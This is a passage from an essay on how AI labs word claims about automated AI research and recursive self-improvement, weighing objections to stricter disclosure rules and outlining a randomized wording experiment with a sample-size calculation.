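Clark's forecast replaces the statement that RSI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." The forecast has a probability, a date and a named forecaster, so people can check it later. It's still not ideal, because a model could train its successor without having designed it. Anthropic would do better to publish a forecast of the event it defines, or a range of its staff's estimates if they disagree.

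The new version is about as long as the four paragraphs it replaces, so following the rules doesn't have to make a text longer. It is also no milder, since many readers would probably find a 60% chance within three years more alarming than "sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

### Objections

Rules meant to prevent exaggeration could push labs toward understatement, which is just as much an error because it also leads readers to believe something the evidence doesn't support. Shortly before its share sale, Anthropic said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which requires progress at double the usual rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity argued that the company seemed to have already crossed that threshold.

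METR's overall estimate was about double, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz summarizes it. That range leaves open whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but "may imminently meet" implies that it hadn't. Saying that the company might already have crossed it would have been more accurate and more worrying.

Reassuring numbers need the same scrutiny as impressive ones. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or about 40-fold if that gain was fourfold. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that progress would double once people worked about five times as fast. If that guess is right, Anthropic was much closer to doubling than its estimate implied. But the two may define productivity differently, which is another reason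 for labs to explain what they count.

Understating a danger may do far more harm than exaggerating it. That can justify preparing for an unlikely danger, but not calling it likely. A lab that thinks a 10% chance of disaster calls for drastic action can give the 10% figure and argue for acting on it.

A related objection is that careful reports don't get people to act. In September, Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction seems to have drawn a much stronger reaction from Congress than OpenAI's report on automated research did. Anthis and colleagues also note that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to particular frames. Someone who already thinks the choice is between slowing AI down and speeding it up may read any announcement as support for one side.

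Labs can still give plain warnings under these rules, which limit how strongly a lab states its evidence but not how strongly it states what it wants. A lab can write "Congress should require outside audits this year" without a hedge. It's also unclear how much vivid warnings achieve, since September's alarm hadn't led to a law by the end of the month.

Disclosure could also add to a race between labs, because evidence that automation is making one lab's research much faster gives competitors a reason to automate more. This objection is strongest for details of how a lab automates its work. A lab can explain how it counted or rated tasks without revealing how it trains its models. For figures that are too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues suggest that labs report them confidentially to auditors or governments, which could release totals for the whole industry.

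METR's work at Anthropic is an example of a compromise. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew where the gaps were.

Labs may be the wrong source for descriptions of automated AI research, because they have products and shares to sell and they choose what to measure. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that labs are in the best position to measure early signs of automation, such as how many experiments agents run and how often they make errors. Outsiders don't have those records. It is sensible for labs to collect the data and for someone else to check and interpret it.

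Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations about as much access as its internal risk teams have, so that they can monitor measures like its 26% figure. Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. They warn that auditors who depend on a lab for income or access may be reluctant to report problems. The strongest protection they describe is mandatory audits in which the lab doesn't choose its auditor.

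### The missing experiment

Researchers could test most of the wording rules by showing two randomly assigned groups different versions of one lab text and asking what it claims. Comparing Anthropic's opening with the rewritten one wouldn't work well, because the new version includes facts that the original leaves for later, and any difference in the answers could come from those facts. Both groups should get the same facts, with changes only to the headline, the wording or the position of a caveat.

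The main questions would be ones the text answers, such as whether the company says that AI can already build its successor without people, or that its engineers are eight times as productive. Researchers should record whether each wrong answer overstates or understates what the text says, since a version that stopped some people from overestimating automation might lead others to dismiss it. They should also ask people to summarize the text for a friend, to see which qualifications they keep.

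Questions about worry should be separate from questions about comprehension, because someone can be very worried after understanding the text perfectly, or calm after misreading it. Half the participants should answer the worry questions first, in case answering one set affects answers to the other.

Suppose that half the readers of the original text answer a question correctly, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55%. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

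*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the starting share (0.5) and *d* is the difference to detect (0.05). The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, so that if the wording made no difference, the test would wrongly find one only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that a real five-point difference would show up in four out of five such experiments. This gives

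*n* = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,570

people per group, or about 3,140 in total. The same groups would be large enough to detect a change in worry of a tenth of a standard deviation.

Detecting a ten-point change would take only about 390 people per group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. With groups of 100, roughly the number who read the "Doomsday" articles in the study of human-like language, a study could reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more. A lab's choice of words might well have a smaller effect than that and still matter when millions of people read the news.

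The researchers could test three changes at once without recruiting more people. They would write eight versions, one for each combination of old and new headline, caveat position and forecast wording, and show each person one version. For each change, half of the 3,140 people would see the old form and half the new. Finding out whether two changes work better together would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size. The larger sample might be worth paying for, because in the press-release trial the only sign of better headlines came from the group that got both changes.

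If clearer wording improved understanding without reducing worry, labs would have little reason to fear that being precise would weaken their warnings. If worry also fell, the researchers could check whether it fell mainly among people who would otherwise have overestimated what the text claimed. To study news coverage, they could give the same versions to working journalists, ask for a headline and a first paragraph, and measure how far each departs from the lab's text.
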